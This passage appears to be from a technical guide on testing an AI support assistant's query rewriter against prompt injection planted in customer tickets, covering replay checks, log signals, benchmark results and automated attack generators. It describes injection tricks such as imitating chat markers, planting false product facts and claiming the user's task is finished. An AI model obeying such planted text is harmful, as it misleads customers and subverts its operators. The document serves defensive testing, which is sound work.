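Repeated trials may also give less evidence than their number suggests. If each of the four planted texts always succeeded or always failed, whatever the customer's question, the 200 trials would have tested only four cases. Even if all four failed, the true success rate for texts of that kind could be as high as 53%. This limit applies only to attacks like those tested. An attacker who studies the assistant may do better, so a second test should let someone revise each failed text, up to a stated number of attempts.

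### Two checks on the cause

The first check tests whether the bad query caused the bad answer. The tester takes a run in which the answer changed and replaces its queries with those from a clean run of the same question. The tester then reruns the later steps, keeping everything else the same, including the planted text. This is a small version of Pan and colleagues' experiment with saved subtask lists.

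Suppose the tester does this for all 24 bad answers in the example. Eighteen return to normal, but the marker still appears in the other six. The planted text must have reached those six by another route, probably through the ticket-archive agent. Isolating the rewriter would then cut the overall rate from 12% to about 3%. The tester should repeat each replay several times, because an answer can also change by chance. The tester should also put the bad queries into a run without any planted text, to see whether they can spoil an answer on their own.

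In 40% of runs in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the agents' first, general queries had already found the attacker's pages on the invented measure, even with ordinary coverage. Clean follow-up queries would have come too late in those runs.

The second check tests isolation directly by keeping the customer's question fixed and swapping the untrusted documents, for instance from an empty archive to ordinary tickets, then to tickets with markers. A fully isolated rewriter should receive the same prompt each time, apart from details such as timestamps. The tester should compare these prompts character by character, because a leaked ticket may not affect the query in every run. The software should also call the rewriter equally often with each set of documents.

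If the rewriter receives an item from a fixed list, its prompt can differ between runs when the item does. The tester should therefore compare only runs with the same item, where any difference in the prompt is a leak. In anchored free search, documents are supposed to change the queries, so swapping documents can measure only how often a marker gets into the queries.

A company that can't see the rewriter's prompt, perhaps because a supplier runs it, has to compare outputs. Matched pairs of runs make this easier. Luo and colleagues reused the saved result of every model call until the first planted page appeared, so each pair had an identical start. They then looked only at pairs with different outcomes. Provenance tagging, for example, kept the attacker's product out of first place in eight pairs and never put it there. If tagging had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely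 to go either way, and a result this one-sided would occur with probability

$$2 \times (1/2)^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

### Signs of failure in the logs

Tests can't include every text that an outsider might write, so the company should also look for signs of failure in normal use. It needs to store the customer's question, the rewriter's prompt and output, an identifier for each document the rewriter read, and whatever each agent received. These records may contain names and addresses, so few people should have access to them. Useful signs include:

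- A query contains a term found in no customer message and not in the staff glossary.
- A query contains a sentence about how to write the reply.
- Part of the customer's question has no matching query.
- The queries for several agents all move to the same new subject.
- The same unfamiliar term appears in searches for unrelated customers.

The last sign is especially useful when the searches can be linked to one document. If "Veldo" appears in queries from 12 of the 40 runs in which the rewriter read ticket 4471, and in none from 5,000 other runs, the pattern points to the ticket, even though each query may look harmless. The name of a new firmware version could produce a similar pattern after staff mention it in one ticket, so someone still has to read the document.

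Tools that trace an answer back to its sources may point to the wrong document. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tools that identify which retrieved passages most influenced an answer. In the Veldo attack, such a tool might identify the web pages about boosters as the source, because the web-search agent never read ticket 4471. Tracing the answer back to the ticket would require a record of the rewriter's input.

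*AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that traces an injection back through the steps of a run. In an exploratory test on 45 cases where an injection was stored in one session and took effect in a later one, the method found the entry point more than 85% of the time. It works less well when an agent doesn't record its reasoning. The router company's rewriter returns only three short queries, so the document identifiers matter even more for tracing.

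### Whether the assistant still answers well

An assistant that refuses every question would pass all of these attack tests, so the company must also measure how often the assistant answers correctly without an attack and how often it still helps the customer during one. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures alongside attack success. The table gives some of its results for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo. The attack imitates the markers that separate messages in a chat.

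| Protection | Attack succeeded | User's task completed during attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 16.2% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.0% | 33.8% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

With Prompt Guard, the agent completed fewer tasks during the attack than with no protection, because Prompt Guard discards any tool result it flags, including the information the agent needed. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would have succeeded, despite Prompt Guard's excellent results in the first and last columns.

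The router company's clean questions should include some that isolation makes harder, such as "What about the second one?" and questions about faults that staff describe only in old tickets. Some should contain legitimate instructions, such as a request not to suggest buying anything. The tester should compare the isolated assistant with the original on the same questions. The tester should also check whether the searches still find the right documents, because the model can answer correctly after a worse search if it already knew the fact.

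### Why a large set of similar attacks misleads

Testers often use automated tools to write attacks, so they can easily collect thousands. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) shows that a larger collection isn't necessarily more useful. It compares two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Both tools train a model to write injections by rewarding it for successful ones. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

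The researchers then trained the target models to resist each collection, using two methods. One rewards a model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and the other teaches it to copy correct actions. They tested the trained models with three attacks not seen in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The last column is for a third collection, from the researchers' own tool.

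| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks against both models, but training on them gave the weaker protection in three of the four comparisons. This is probably because both tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Each tool has a feature meant to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

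To measure variety more directly, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack misled the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. Another model judged how fully those strategies explained a separate set of attacks, giving a score $E$ from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stopped rising early in training. The researchers' own tool reached about 0.60. It earns an extra reward of

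$$r = s\,(1 - E),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Here $E$ measures how well the strategies already found explain the new attack, so repeating a known trick earns almost nothing extra.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. The three comparisons that went against PISmith's attacks differed by eight, one and two tasks out of 40. The largest difference is about 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three, so variety may not account for all of its advantage. A model scored the variety, and nobody has checked its scores against human judgment. He and colleagues don't claim that a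 lack of variety is the only cause.

A test set can have the same fault as the training attacks in those experiments. Suppose 190 of the router company's 200 trials use reworded versions of one instruction, and none changes the query. The other ten use a plausible remark about a product, and five of those change it. The overall success rate is 2.5%, but the rate for the remark is 50%. The company should report results separately for each attack mechanism, including instructions, false facts, relevant-looking products and suggestions to stop searching.

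Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, make the same argument about testing. Let $C$ be all the types of attack, $S$ the types in a test, and $R_c$ the share of attacks of type $c$ that a system survives. An attacker will look for the weakest point, but the test can find only the weakest point among the types it includes:

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ge \min_{c \in C} R_c.$$

In one cited test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, after up to 150 attempts in each. When the attacker could use only one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

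Tests should also vary how text enters the system. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results, and found that they became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. A company that tested only with planted tickets could miss a similar change.

### What public benchmarks score

Public benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but they are of little use for testing a query rewriter. AgentDojo scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's task succeeded. WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, comes closer to stage-by-stage testing because it scores an attack's intermediate success separately from whether it reached the attacker's final goal. Neither benchmark scores the search query.

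Recent benchmarks examine agents' research more closely. HAE-GEO, described by Luo and colleagues, follows an agent from its first contact with false evidence to its attempts to verify and correct that evidence. Agent-Fence covers 14 types of attack, including manipulation of an agent's plan, and counts failures that a reviewer can find in the record of a run. Neither benchmark's description mentions a separate score for rewritten queries. MosaicLeaks, by Gurung and colleagues, does examine queries, but for private information. Tran and colleagues list the usual measures for RAG as answer accuracy, attack success and the quality of retrieved passages. A steered query could affect all three, but none of them assesses the query itself.

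*MetaPI* (2026) describes a way to turn existing agent benchmarks into injection tests. The method starts with the write actions a task needs, which change something outside the agent, and traces the information they depend on. A web search only reads, so a steered query would probably matter in such a test only if it affected a later write action.

The closest published scores come from individual experiments. Pan and colleagues measured the share of subquestions that favoured the attacker's account, and Luo and colleagues counted runs in which a follow-up query named the invented measure. The router company could use similar scores, but it also has to score the first queries, because its original rewriter reads tickets before it writes any queries. Luo and colleagues' count starts with the second round of searches.
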